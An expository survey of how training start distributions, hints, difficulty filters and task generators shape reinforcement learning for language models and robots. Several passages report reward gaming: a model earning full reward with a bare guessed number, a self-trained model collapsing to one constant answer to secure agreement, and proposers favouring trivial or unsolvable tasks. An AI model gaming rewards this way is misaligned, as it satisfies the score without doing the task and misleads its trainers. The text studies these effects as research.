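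Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must be right, and the policy gets each step right with probability p. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a complete attempt then succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.5 and n = 16, that is one attempt in 65,536. If the only reward comes at the end, almost all attempts produce no training signal.

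If the trainer supplies the first 15 steps, the policy has to find only the last one, and it succeeds about half the time. Once it has learned that step, the trainer supplies only the first 14, so the policy again has just one new step to learn. Repeating this back to the first step replaces one search of about 65,536 attempts with 16 searches of about two attempts each. This calculation assumes that the steps are equally hard and that the policy keeps what it learned about the later ones.

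Amani and colleagues built a task with this structure. A language model reads 16 random bits and writes two bits for each. The first is a free choice, and the second must equal a parity calculated from the input bit, the free bit and the previous parity. One mistake makes the whole answer wrong, so a random answer is right once in 65,536 times. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model, 1,024 worked examples. Supervised training on these followed by ordinary reinforcement learning never got beyond a reward of 0.1, which the model received just for writing the right number of bits. When the researchers revealed most of each solution and gradually hid more of it, the model learned the task in under 700 training iterations. An older method called R3, which mixes early and late starting points throughout training, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.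 The order of the starting points therefore mattered, as well as the presence of easy ones.

### Covering the states that a good policy visits

Easy starts are not enough if training never reaches the rest of the task. Kakade and Langford, in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), analyzed a learner that can restart from a chosen distribution of states. Write μ(s) for the probability that a training episode starts in state s. Let π* be the best policy, and let ρ*(s) be the share of its time that π* spends in s when its episodes start from the target distribution τ. Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022), in *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, summarize the result as a limit on how far a trained policy π can fall short of the best one:

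J(π*, τ) − J(π, τ) ≤ C · max ρ*(s)/μ(s),

where the maximum runs over all states. The factor C shrinks as training uses up the improvements available from its own starts. The guarantee is weak if a good policy spends much of its time in states from which training rarely starts.

The largest ratio is called the "distribution mismatch coefficient", and *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses it to describe how difficult exploration is. According to *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022), such a ratio is finite only if every state with positive probability in the numerator also has positive probability in the denominator. If the denominator is uniform, the ratio is at most the number of states.

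For example, if the best route from the entrance to the exit of a 10,000-square maze crosses 100 squares once each, ρ*(s) is 0.01 for each square on the route and zero for the others.

| Where training episodes start | Largest ratio |
|---|---|
| Evenly along the best route | 1 |
| Evenly over the whole maze | 100 |
| Only on the last 10 squares of the route | Infinite |
| Only at the entrance | Infinite |

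If the ratio is infinite, the bound guarantees nothing, but training may still succeed, since a robot that starts at the entrance may wander into the rest of the maze. A robot that always starts on the last 10 squares will soon score very well in training, but it gets no practice on the other 90. That score does not enter the bound, because both terms on the bound's left side use the target distribution.

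In practice, nobody knows in advance which states the best policy visits. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, an online history of such theorems, lists this one as assuming "an oracle to the optimal state distribution". Sharma and colleagues use a few demonstrations as a substitute. They also tested the principle in a simulated task of arranging objects on a table, training one agent from the usual starts and another from states that the optimal policy visits. The second agent learned faster, and its final performance was nearly 18% better. Both agents were evaluated from the usual starts, so the difference comes from their policies.

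### Reverse curricula, stored states and Go-Explore

A reverse curriculum begins near the goal and moves the start backward as the agent improves. *Exploring Restart Distributions* (Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues, 2018) describes two early versions. In 2017, Florensa and colleagues generated starts around a known goal. In 2018, Salimans and Chen took starts from a single expert demonstration of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, and a standard learning algorithm then achieved a high score. Amani and colleagues discuss a similar method, Backplay, which also used a single demonstration and trained agents that could outperform an imperfect demonstrator.

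Zhu and Han cite evidence that performance can drop sharply when a curriculum moves every problem to an earlier stage at the same time, and that skills from previous stages can deteriorate.

Tavakoli and colleagues trained an agent without an expert. The agent saves states it has visited, and 10% of its training experience comes from episodes that restart in one of them. They tried three ways of choosing the state: picking at random from recent ones, favoring those where the agent's prediction of future reward was most wrong, and picking from the agent's highest-scoring episodes. They report gains on all four simulated control problems, with the largest where exploration was hard. They evaluated every policy from the original starting states.

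Changing the starts can change which policy is best if the learner cannot store separate behavior for every state. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so improving its behavior in one state may worsen it in another. Suppose a small network cannot tell two corridors apart, and the exit is on the left in the first and on the right in the second. If 70% of training episodes start in the first corridor, always turning left is the better of the two fixed choices and succeeds 70% of the time. If 90% of episodes in actual use start in the second corridor, the same policy succeeds only 10% of the time. Tavakoli and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping the original starts in the mixture and using networks with ample capacity.

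Restarting from high-scoring episodes can also shift the agent's start distribution toward easy cases when the goal changes from episode to episode. Episodes with easy goals tend to earn high scores. The agent saves their states, restarts from them, earns more high scores on the same easy goals and saves those episodes too, until the memory contains little else. The researchers only wanted the agent to revisit promising states, so they store each restarted episode under the original episode it came from and limit how many can accumulate there. The environment's own starts then continue to determine the range of goals.

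Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, relies even more heavily on restarts. It saves the states it encounters, resets the game to a promising one, explores from there, and repeats until it finds a complete solution. Tavakoli and colleagues credit it with the best results at the time on the hardest Atari exploration games, but note that its rule for recognizing promising states was rather specific to those games.

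Critics objected that this search depended on resets and determinism. A robot in a kitchen cannot restore an earlier moment exactly. In a deterministic game, a solution found through resets is a fixed sequence of moves, like those of the Brute, and may fail if one move arrives late. The reply was that the search was only the first phase. In the second, Go-Explore used imitation learning to train a neural network on the solution, with randomness added to the game so that the network had to respond to the screen. The network's score under randomness, unlike the score of the discovered route, is evidence of a better policy. The second phase answers the objection about determinism but only part of the one about resets. The finished policy can play without resets, but the search still needs a simulator that can restore saved states.

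### Part of a solution as a hint

Restoring an earlier state is easy with a language model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens, or pieces of text, that the model has written so far. The model adds each new token to the end. A trainer who pastes in the first half of a solution therefore puts the model in the same state as if it had written that half itself.

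Amani and colleagues' method, AdaBack, sets the length of this hint separately for each problem. The model receives a share h of a reference solution, and AdaBack draws h at random from a range that is initially 0 to 1. The model then completes the solution several times. If its average reward reaches a threshold, normally 0.5, h becomes the new upper limit and the lower limit returns to 0. Otherwise, h becomes the lower limit. For example, a success at 0.6 gives a range of 0 to 0.6, a failure at 0.2 then narrows it to 0.2 to 0.6, and a success at 0.4 changes it to 0 to 0.4.

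The table compares AdaBack with ordinary reinforcement learning on Llama 3 models of two sizes, tested without hints. All the models first had supervised training on the same worked solutions, so AdaBack had no access to extra answers.

| Test accuracy | Ordinary, 1B | AdaBack, 1B | Ordinary, 3B | AdaBack, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 36.7% | 43.2% | 72.7% | 70.7% |
| GSM8K in base 7 | 14.4% | 24.5% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
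| Two GSM8K problems joined together | 6.9% | 11.3% | 42.7% | 42.2% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7.4% | 9.5% | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| DeepScaleR (harder mathematics) | 7.1% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 12.5% |

AdaBack did better in eight of the ten comparisons. Amani and colleagues found no benefit from it when a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning soon solved nearly all the training problems, as an instruction-tuned 3B model did on MATH. Hints can help a model find its first successes, but such a model already succeeds often without them.

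Zhu and Han, whose hint experiment appeared earlier, designed a different rule for problems that a model initially cannot solve at all. Their Monotone Frontier Curriculum divides a stronger model's solution into steps and limits how many the student may receive, starting with the full solution. On each visit to a problem, the trainer gives the student a random number of steps, from zero up to the limit. If the student succeeds, that number becomes the new limit. Otherwise, the limit stays the same. Zhu and Han reason that a failure is weak evidence about what a rapidly improving model will manage later, while a success shows that the shorter hint is enough. For a ten-step solution, the chance of getting no hint starts at 1 in 11, rises to 1 in 5 when the limit falls to four steps, and reaches 100% when the limit is zero.

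Zhu and Han explain that these methods cannot be ranked by training reward, because each one chooses how much help the model gets. Their ordinary GRPO run used no hints and contained both easy and hard problems, so its reward is not comparable either. Reward is even less informative for AdaBack, which adjusts the hints to keep average reward near the threshold. While it does so, improvement in the model appears mainly as shorter hints.

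Zhu and Han validated all four training methods on the same 200 held-out problems, without giving hints during validation. The methods reached roughly similar levels after 1,200 steps, although the three that used hints in training improved faster at first. The final tests on Qwen3-1.7B included a separate score for the 22 problems that the untrained model had failed in all 64 attempts.

| Success without hints | All 200 problems | The 22 hardest |
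|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 0.6% |
| GRPO on 2,000 problems | 68.6% | 23.9% |
| Fixed mixture of hint lengths | 66.9% | 25.6% |
| AdaBack | 67.2% | 29.5% |
| Monotone Frontier Curriculum | 68.2% | 31.8% |

The methods with hints did no better than GRPO overall on the 200 problems, but they did better on the hardest ones. The new curriculum's 7.9-point lead there is 14 more successes in 176 attempts, which is a small sample. The hint methods needed only 128 training problems, but they also used solutions from a much stronger model. Copying those solutions does not explain the gain, because supervised training on the same 128 solutions raised the average over the nine benchmarks by only 3 points, compared with 10.5 for the new curriculum.

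### When a model depends on its hints

A model that always receives the beginning of a solution may learn to finish solutions without learning to start them. If this happens, its training reward with these hints rises, while its validation score without them stays flat or falls.

Amani and colleagues noticed a milder form of this problem. When AdaBack always drew h from its current range, the model rarely saw the difficult problems without a hint. Training converged more slowly, and the training prompts no longer resembled the validation prompts. The researchers removed the hint completely in 10% of cases, which helped close this gap and sped up early training.

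Zhu and Han describe the problem mathematically. Let M be the share of training prompts without a hint. A small learning step of size η changes the model's unaided score by approximately

η · [M · A + (1 − M) · B].

Here A measures how far learning from unhinted prompts moves the model in the direction that improves its unaided score, and B measures the same for hinted prompts. If the unhinted problems are a fair sample of the target distribution, A is expected to be positive or zero. B can have either sign. For example, it is negative if the model adapts so closely to the teacher's style that its unaided answers get worse.

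Raising M therefore helps only once the model sometimes succeeds without hints. If all its unhinted attempts fail, GRPO gets no signal from them and A is close to zero. In Zhu and Han's runs, M leveled off at about 0.40 under AdaBack and reached about 0.60 under their own curriculum. The higher share is consistent with their curriculum's better results, but they did not vary M independently of the rest of the method. Their curriculum also makes the unhinted prompts an unrepresentative sample, because it removes the hint most often on problems where the model already needs little help. A rising score on unhinted training prompts could therefore still be partly a start effect, and only a fixed validation set avoids this.

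Researchers can also change the form of the hint. AdaBack has the model continue a partial solution, whereas Zhu and Han put the steps in the prompt and tell the model to reconstruct the whole argument from the beginning. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) first lets the model try without help. It then shows the model part of a solution along with its first answer and score, and instructs it to write a new standalone solution without mentioning any of these. The new answer has the same form as an unaided one, but the model might not have been able to reach it alone. The long prompt also sometimes led the model to choose the right option but write it in the wrong format.

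### Optimizing only the initial noise

Training with hints changes both the starting conditions and the network's weights. In diffusion policies, which are robot controllers that refine random noise into a movement, a trainer can instead freeze the weights and optimize only the noise.

Such a controller normally draws a fresh noise vector w for each movement, or short series of movements. If the refinement adds no further randomness, the robot's situation s and the noise w determine the movement, π(s, w). *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random draw with a small trained network that takes s as input and outputs w. During training, the frozen controller is treated as part of the environment. Choosing w in situation s leads to situation s′ with probability P(s′ | s, π(s, w)), so a standard reinforcement-learning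 algorithm can treat w as the action.

On a physical robot arm, this raised success at putting a cube in a bowl from 2 to 9 out of 10 attempts, after about 40 practice episodes. With π0, a large general-purpose controller, success at switching on a toaster rose from 5 to 18 out of 20 attempts. Success at placing a spoon on a plate rose from 15 to 19 out of 20, which could easily be due to chance.

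The combined policy π(s, σ(s)), where σ is the noise selector, has improved, but the frozen controller π has not. The controller still makes the same movement for any given situation and noise, and if the owner removed the selector, success with the toaster should fall back to about 25%. For the combined policy, the gain is a policy effect, as with the noise-setting devices discussed earlier. The selector also responds to each new situation during the task, so it has learned something about how to act and found more than a lucky start.

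The constant noise vectors in *You've Got a Golden Ticket* cannot respond in this way, yet they beat fresh random noise in 46 of 51 tasks. In one test on a physical robot, the best vector raised success at picking up a block from 80% to 98% over 50 held-out episodes. Another vector from the same search, used with the same frozen network, succeeded in only 2 of 50.

Held-out episodes are essential here because the searches are short. For a banana-picking task with a 50% success rate, the researchers tried ten vectors five times each. Even if every vector succeeded half the time, there would still be about an 87% chance that the best one scored at least four out of five. The chosen vector succeeded on 68% of 50 held-out episodes, which is a much better estimate of its success rate than its score in the search.

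After deployment, a noise selector needs only the robot's own observations, and a constant vector does not need even those. But a hint taken from a reference solution requires somebody to have solved the problem already, so its start effect disappears when a user asks a new question.

Noise selection is also limited to behavior that the frozen network can already produce, though that behavior can go beyond the demonstrations. In the obstacle task described earlier, a few constant vectors led the robot along a route that no demonstration supported. Wagenmaker and colleagues warn that a controller trained on very narrow data may offer too few options, and say they cannot predict how much noise selection can improve a given controller. *OGPO* (2026) instead fine-tunes all of the controller's weights.

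## Filtering prompts by difficulty in language-model training

Hints make an individual prompt easier. Trainers can also leave prompts unchanged and choose which ones the model practices on, usually based on how often it already solves them. This can speed up learning, but it also changes the start distribution.

### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO, as described earlier, compares several answers to the same prompt. If answer i in a group of n earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

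Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose n is 8, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If four answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1. If only one is correct, it has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the model.

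Training still uses computing time on these groups, and they become more common as the model improves. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source system for training reasoning models, reports that the number of prompts the model answered correctly every time kept rising during training. Each batch therefore contained fewer prompts the model could learn from, which made the model's updates noisier.

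### Offline and online filters

An offline filter tests each prompt before training begins. In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B attempt about 1.4 million science questions eight times each, and discarded the 413,000 that it solved every time. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, starting with questions that the larger model had solved six or seven times out of eight and holding harder ones in reserve. After each pass through the data, they replaced every question that the small model now solved more than 90% of the time with the easiest one still in reserve.

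Such a filter can select the wrong questions for the model being trained. A question that a 32-billion-parameter model always solves may still be useful for training a 4-billion-parameter model. Eight attempts are also a small sample, because a question with a true pass rate of 0.9 has a 43% chance of being solved all eight times.

An online filter selects prompts based on the current model's answers to them. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the model answers each prompt 16 times, and the prompt enters the batch only if the share of correct answers lies between two thresholds, such as 0.3 and 0.7. The trainer keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full. Dynamic sampling, the version in *DAPO*, rejects a prompt only if all its answers are correct or all are wrong. Rejected prompts stay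 in the data set, so they can be selected later.

Online filters generate extra answers to prompts that they then reject. In *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead train a small model to predict each prompt's pass rate from the history of the run. Their method matched or beat filters that test every candidate, with up to 69% fewer rollouts.

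### The probability of keeping a prompt

If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all n answers are correct with probability pⁿ and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Dynamic sampling keeps the prompt in every other case, so the probability of keeping it is

K(p) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Pass rate p | Kept with 8 answers | Kept with 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
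| 0.001 or 0.999 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% |

Suppose half the prompts in a pool are hard, with a pass rate of 0.05, and half are medium, with a pass rate of 0.5. The model's true accuracy on the pool is 0.275. With eight answers per prompt, the filter keeps 33.7% of the hard prompts and 99.2% of the medium ones, so hard prompts make up only 25% of the batch.

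In the groups that remain, the expected share of correct answers is (p − pⁿ)/K(p), where pⁿ is subtracted because groups with only correct answers were removed. This share is 0.149 for the hard prompts and 0.5 for the medium ones, so accuracy in the kept batch is about 0.41, although the policy has not changed.

Most of this 0.136 rise is a start effect. If the model answered the kept prompts again, it would be right 38.6% of the time, which accounts for 0.111 of the rise. The other 0.025 comes from luck, because a hard prompt usually enters the batch when at least one of its eight answers happens to be correct, and fresh answers would on average be worse. A researcher who compared the model's accuracy on the whole pool with its accuracy in the first filtered batch would see an improvement before any training.

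### When the training curve hides progress

The same filter can hide a real improvement. Suppose training raises the pass rate on the medium prompts and leaves the rate on the hard ones at 0.05.

| Pass rate on the medium prompts | True accuracy on the pool | Accuracy in kept batches | Share of prompts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.41 | 66% |
| 0.80 | 0.425 | 0.58 | 58% |
| 0.95 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 34% |
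| 0.99 | 0.520 | 0.28 | 21% |

True accuracy rises throughout, but accuracy in the kept batches rises and then falls to about half its peak. Once the model has mastered the medium prompts, the filter removes most of them, leaving mostly hard ones.

A narrower filter keeps the training accuracy curve almost flat. Bae and colleagues saved the batches from a run that kept prompts with pass rates between 0.2 and 0.8, and the model in training got about half the answers right throughout. They then tested the initial and final models on all the saved batches. Both did worse on later batches than on earlier ones, and since neither model was changing, the prompts must have become harder. The final model also did better than the initial one on the same batches, an improvement that the flat training curve did not show.

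*DAPO* reports that the final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy, and interprets this as overfitting to the training set. Filtering could produce the same pattern if the reward is averaged only over the batches that were kept. An unfiltered measurement avoids this problem. For example, McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) tracked accuracy on the whole training set in *Manifold Bandits*.

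### Effects on held-out results

Filtering can distort the training curve without harming the policy. *DAPO* added several techniques to GRPO one after another and tested each version on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Dynamic sampling came last and brought the largest gain, from 42% to 50%, equivalent to solving 2.4 more problems. Averaging the score over 32 attempts at each problem reduces chance variation in the answers but not variation between training runs. The gain might also have been different if dynamic sampling had been added first.

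Bae and colleagues compared filters more systematically. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,100 worked solutions and then applied GRPO with different thresholds. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, which was 20.2% before reinforcement learning.

| Share of correct answers required to keep a prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any (ordinary GRPO) | 26.3% |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 28.1% |
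| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8% |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1% |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9% |
| Above 0 | 24.9% |
| Below 1 | 24.2% |

(The paper gives 27.3% for the second row, but the five scores it lists average 28.1%.)

The filters in the last two rows removed only groups whose answers were all wrong, or only groups whose answers were all correct, and accuracy fell by 1.4 and 2.1 points compared with ordinary GRPO. These drops are puzzling because neither sort of group carries any signal about correctness, so removing them should do little harm, although the small rewards for format and language could still differ within such a group. Differences of about two points may therefore be due to chance, including the 1.8-point gain from removing both sorts of group. The evidence for the narrower filters is stronger, because three of them gained at least 3.5 points. The pattern was similar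 for a 7B model, where accuracy rose from 39.6% with ordinary GRPO to 39.9% with the mildest filter and 41.8% with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7.

Judging difficulty online also seemed to help. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, the online filter reached 29.8%, while offline filtering reached 28.4% when a larger model judged the difficulty and 26.3% when the initial model did. The filter with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 passed ordinary GRPO's best validation result in less than half as many training steps, but it rejected so many prompts that each batch took much longer to fill.

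Bae and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for preferring medium prompts. If training penalizes departures from the initial model with strength β, the ideal policy balances reward against the penalty. They argue that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial model to this policy is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is largest at p = 0.5. The expression is a good approximation when β is large, but it is not a valid lower bound, because the exact divergence at p = 0.5 is ln cosh(1/(2β)), which is always smaller. With β = 0.1, the divergence is 4.3 at p = 0.5 and 6.7 at p = 0.1, so there is more to gain from harder prompts. The case for medium prompts therefore rests on the experiments and on the fact that these prompts most often produce mixed groups.

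### Lucky answers to hard prompts

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) supports the preference for medium prompts. The study grouped mathematics problems by how often the untrained model solved them in eight attempts, then trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on each group. Medium problems gave the largest gains, easy ones gave smaller but stable gains, and problems the model never solved helped least. Training on easy and medium problems together gave better results than training on the full data set.

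The researchers also trained the model on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each group. Some of the hard problems improved its accuracy on other problems, but many sharply reduced it, sometimes to below the untrained model's level. In one case, the model answered a geometry problem with just the number 40 and earned the full reward because the number was correct. GRPO gives such lucky answers a large weight, since a single correct answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 when half the answers are correct.

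In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) draw almost the opposite conclusion, arguing that GRPO with dynamic sampling makes too little use of rare correct answers. They show that filtering multiplies the average advantage of correct answers to a prompt by 1/(1 − pⁿ⁻¹) and that of wrong answers by 1/(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹). With n = 8 and p = 0.1, these factors are 1.00 and 1.92, so the average penalty for a wrong answer nearly doubles while the average reward for a correct one barely changes.

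However, the average penalty rises only because the filter has removed many wrong answers whose advantage was zero. Within each remaining group, the advantages are unchanged and still sum to zero. The formula therefore does not show that filtering pushes the model away from wrong answers more strongly, relative to correct ones.

Gan and colleagues' remedy may work for another reason. It doubles the advantage of correct answers whenever fewer than half the answers in a group are correct. This raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by about 5 points over the best alternative, for both a 4B and an 8B model, though they report each method's best checkpoint, which tends to inflate all the scores. The result does not directly contradict the single-problem experiments, because the doubling also applies to prompts that the model solves 20% or 40% of the time, where a correct answer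 is less likely to be a fluke. Whether a rare success deserves extra weight depends on whether the reasoning behind it was sound, which a program that checks only the final answer cannot determine.

### Hard and rare prompts that never enter training

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises a more lasting concern about dynamic sampling. It argues that because every prompt gets the same number of answers, the filter will usually discard difficult prompts, and training will concentrate on a narrow band of medium ones. By the formula for K(p), a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 has a 98% chance of contributing at least once in ten visits, assuming eight answers per visit and an unchanged policy. The chance falls to 55% for a pass rate of 0.01 and to 8% for 0.001.

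Dynamic sampling is not the original cause, because the groups it rejects would have taught the model nothing under ordinary GRPO either. It only replaces them so that each update draws on a full batch. In the example with two halves, hard prompts supply 25% of the informative groups with or without the filter. The underlying problem is that eight answers are too few for a prompt with a very low pass rate, so *Reinforce-Ada* varies the number of answers per prompt. At a pass rate of 0.01, 64 answers would include at least one success 47% of the time, compared with 8% for eight answers. Hints are another way to obtain a first success.

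Narrower filters discard useful groups. The most successful filter in Bae and colleagues' experiments admits a prompt to the batch only if between 5 and 11 of its 16 answers are correct. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 meets this condition on 92% of visits, while one with a pass rate of 0.05 meets it about once in 1,200 visits, even though 56% of its groups contain at least one correct answer. The model therefore gets almost no practice on such a prompt until practice on other prompts has made it easier. The saved batches became more difficult over time, which suggests that hard prompts often did become easier in this way, but the average difficulty of a batch doesn't show which prompts never entered one.

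Discarding prompts after only a few failures can also remove useful problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* compares training sets made of problems that the model solved at least once in two, four or eight attempts. Allowing more attempts added harder problems, and the results almost always improved.

Filters that predict difficulty can make a mistake permanent. If the predictor underestimates a prompt's pass rate, the trainer stops selecting that prompt, and the predictor gets no new evidence to correct the estimate. Qu and colleagues criticize earlier methods for judging each prompt only by its own history, which leaves stale estimates for rarely selected prompts. Their own predictor also learns from the results of other prompts. McKenzie and colleagues make a prompt's estimate less certain the longer the prompt goes unused, so the selector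 sometimes tries it again.

Filtering may also reduce practice on rare kinds of prompts, even if they are not especially hard. McKenzie and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 17,000 mathematics problems and changed only the rule for selecting prompts. Dynamic sampling produced the strongest learning signal, but the model did poorly on benchmarks with problems of a kind less common in the training data, such as Chinese mathematics competitions. No rule was best on every benchmark. The researchers suggest that the standard implementation is partly responsible, because it fills each batch with prompts in order of arrival and skips any surplus. In an unbalanced data set, this may leave the model with very little practice on the rarer kinds.

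Sometimes a filter leaves too few prompts for training. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *RLPR* that removing uniform groups could eliminate over 90% of the training prompts for Llama and Gemma models. Training then required much more computation, and smaller batches made it unstable, so they trained the RLVR baselines for these models without the filter. With eight answers per prompt and the same pass rate for every prompt, fewer than 10% of prompts would remain only if that rate were below 1.3% or above 98.7%. A mixture of very easy and very hard prompts could produce the same removal rate, so that rate alone cannot show whether the models needed easier or harder prompts.

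The missing filter also complicates the comparison with the paper's own method, which kept a related filter. For Llama, that method averaged 42.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 38.5% for the RLVR baseline, and part of the gap may come from prompt selection. When the researchers removed the method's filter in a separate test on a Qwen model, accuracy fell by 2.9 points on one benchmark and 1.4 on another.

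### Choosing prompts that the scorer can judge

Trainers may also select prompts for reasons other than difficulty, such as how reliably they can score the answers. *RLPR* describes VeriFree, a method that rewards a model according to the probability it gives to a reference answer. This probability is unstable for long answers, so VeriFree drops every prompt whose reference answer has more than seven tokens. *RLPR* criticizes this filter for greatly reducing the variety of the data. Chen and colleagues removed open-ended mathematics questions, most of which asked for proofs, because they led to excessively long responses. In both cases, the training reward does not measure performance on the kind of question that the trainers removed.

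Selecting prompts that are easy to score can still improve the policy. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without giving it the correct answers. The model answered each problem 32 times and was rewarded for every answer that matched the most common one. When it trained on about 17,400 problems, its accuracy on held-out competitions at first rose about as fast as it did in training with the correct answers, but peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, which guaranteed agreement.

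The researchers then trained only on the easiest third of the problems, selected either by the initial model's pass rate, which requires the correct answers, or by how often its answers agreed, which does not. Both selections greatly delayed the collapse, and held-out accuracy became comparable to that of a model trained with the correct answers on the whole set. Since the held-out problems did not change, the difference came from the policy. One likely reason is that the most common answer is more often correct on easy problems, which makes the reward more reliable. The smaller number of problems may also have helped. Shafayat and colleagues attribute the stability of a similar run on 30 test problems to the set's small size.

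Training on human preferences also depends on imperfect scores. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model scores new answers during reinforcement learning. If all the answers to a prompt are equally good, small errors can still give them different scores. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the scores, so the errors can influence training as much as real differences in quality.

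This is a reason to remove prompts with very similar scores, as the filter in *RLPR* does. Bae and colleagues extend their theory to reward models and propose the variance of the scores as a measure of how much the language model can learn from a prompt. But if the reward model's errors are independent of quality, this variance is the sum of the variance in true quality and the variance of the errors. A filter that keeps high-variance prompts will therefore also favor prompts on which the reward model is erratic. To distinguish the two sources of variance, trainers need a separate measure of the reward model's reliability, such as agreement with human raters.

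Selecting prompts by how often the reward model agrees with human raters is another way to raise a metric by changing the starting conditions. Suppose agreement is 90% on half of users' requests and 60% on the other half, for an average of 75%. If a trainer keeps only the first half, agreement in training rises to 90%, but the reward model has not improved. The policy also gets no direct training on the requests that are hard to judge.

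In safety training, the prompts that a difficulty filter removes may be among the most important. For example, a question about lethal doses of a medicine could come from a nurse or from a person at risk of suicide, and raters may disagree about the best answer. If the filter removes such questions, the model's behavior on them depends on how it generalizes from clearer cases. A test that uses the same filter cannot detect a failure on these questions.

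Difficulty filters pose a different problem for safety, because even a very high pass rate may not be good enough. Suppose a model responds acceptably to a certain harmful request 99.5% of the time. An offline filter that discards every prompt with eight acceptable answers in a row would have a 96% chance of discarding this one. If users made the request a million times, the model would still give about 5,000 harmful answers. Dynamic sampling would also skip the prompt on most visits, but it would keep the groups that contained a harmful answer. One harmful answer among eight has an advantage of −2.65, so GRPO would strongly discourage it.

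## Tasks chosen or written by a learned generator

A learned generator supplies new tasks throughout training, whereas a filter can only choose among existing prompts. The generator may be a neural network that draws mazes, a program that edits them, or a language model that writes problems for itself to solve. It usually has its own reward, so the start distribution results from a second optimization, and that reward largely determines whether the learner gets useful practice.

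### Rewarding success, failure or something in between

Papers on language models often call the generator the proposer and the learner the solver. Suppose the solver attempts each new task several times, and let s be the share of attempts that succeed. (Earlier formulas used s for a starting condition. In this section, x stands for a task or level.)

If a proposer's reward were s, the fraction of attempts that solve its task, it would do best by posing trivial tasks such as 1 + 1. If the reward were 1 − s, it would do best by posing tasks that nobody can solve. Either way, all attempts at a task have the same result, which gives GRPO no training signal. Absolute Zero, a 2025 system in which one model writes and solves coding tasks, avoids both extremes. According to *CompassPlay* (2026), its proposer earns 1 − s only when s is strictly between 0 and 1.

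*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant for a model that plants bugs in software and then repairs them. The proposer receives −1 for a malformed task, −α if all attempts succeed or all fail, and 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeed and α = 0.8.

Other systems reward the proposer most for tasks of intermediate difficulty. In R-Zero, another 2025 system, the proposer earns min(s, 1 − s), but here s is the share of answers that match the most common one, so the system needs no correct answer. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer earns exp(−(v − 0.25)²/0.02), where v = s(1 − s) is the variance of the results and s is the share of attempts that succeed. This reward peaks at 1 when half the attempts succeed.

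| Successes in eight attempts | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, s | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Failure, 1 − s | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 1 − s, only if 0 < s < 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Bug planting | −0.80 | 0.78 | 0.10 | −0.58 | −0.80 |
| Variance | 0.04 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

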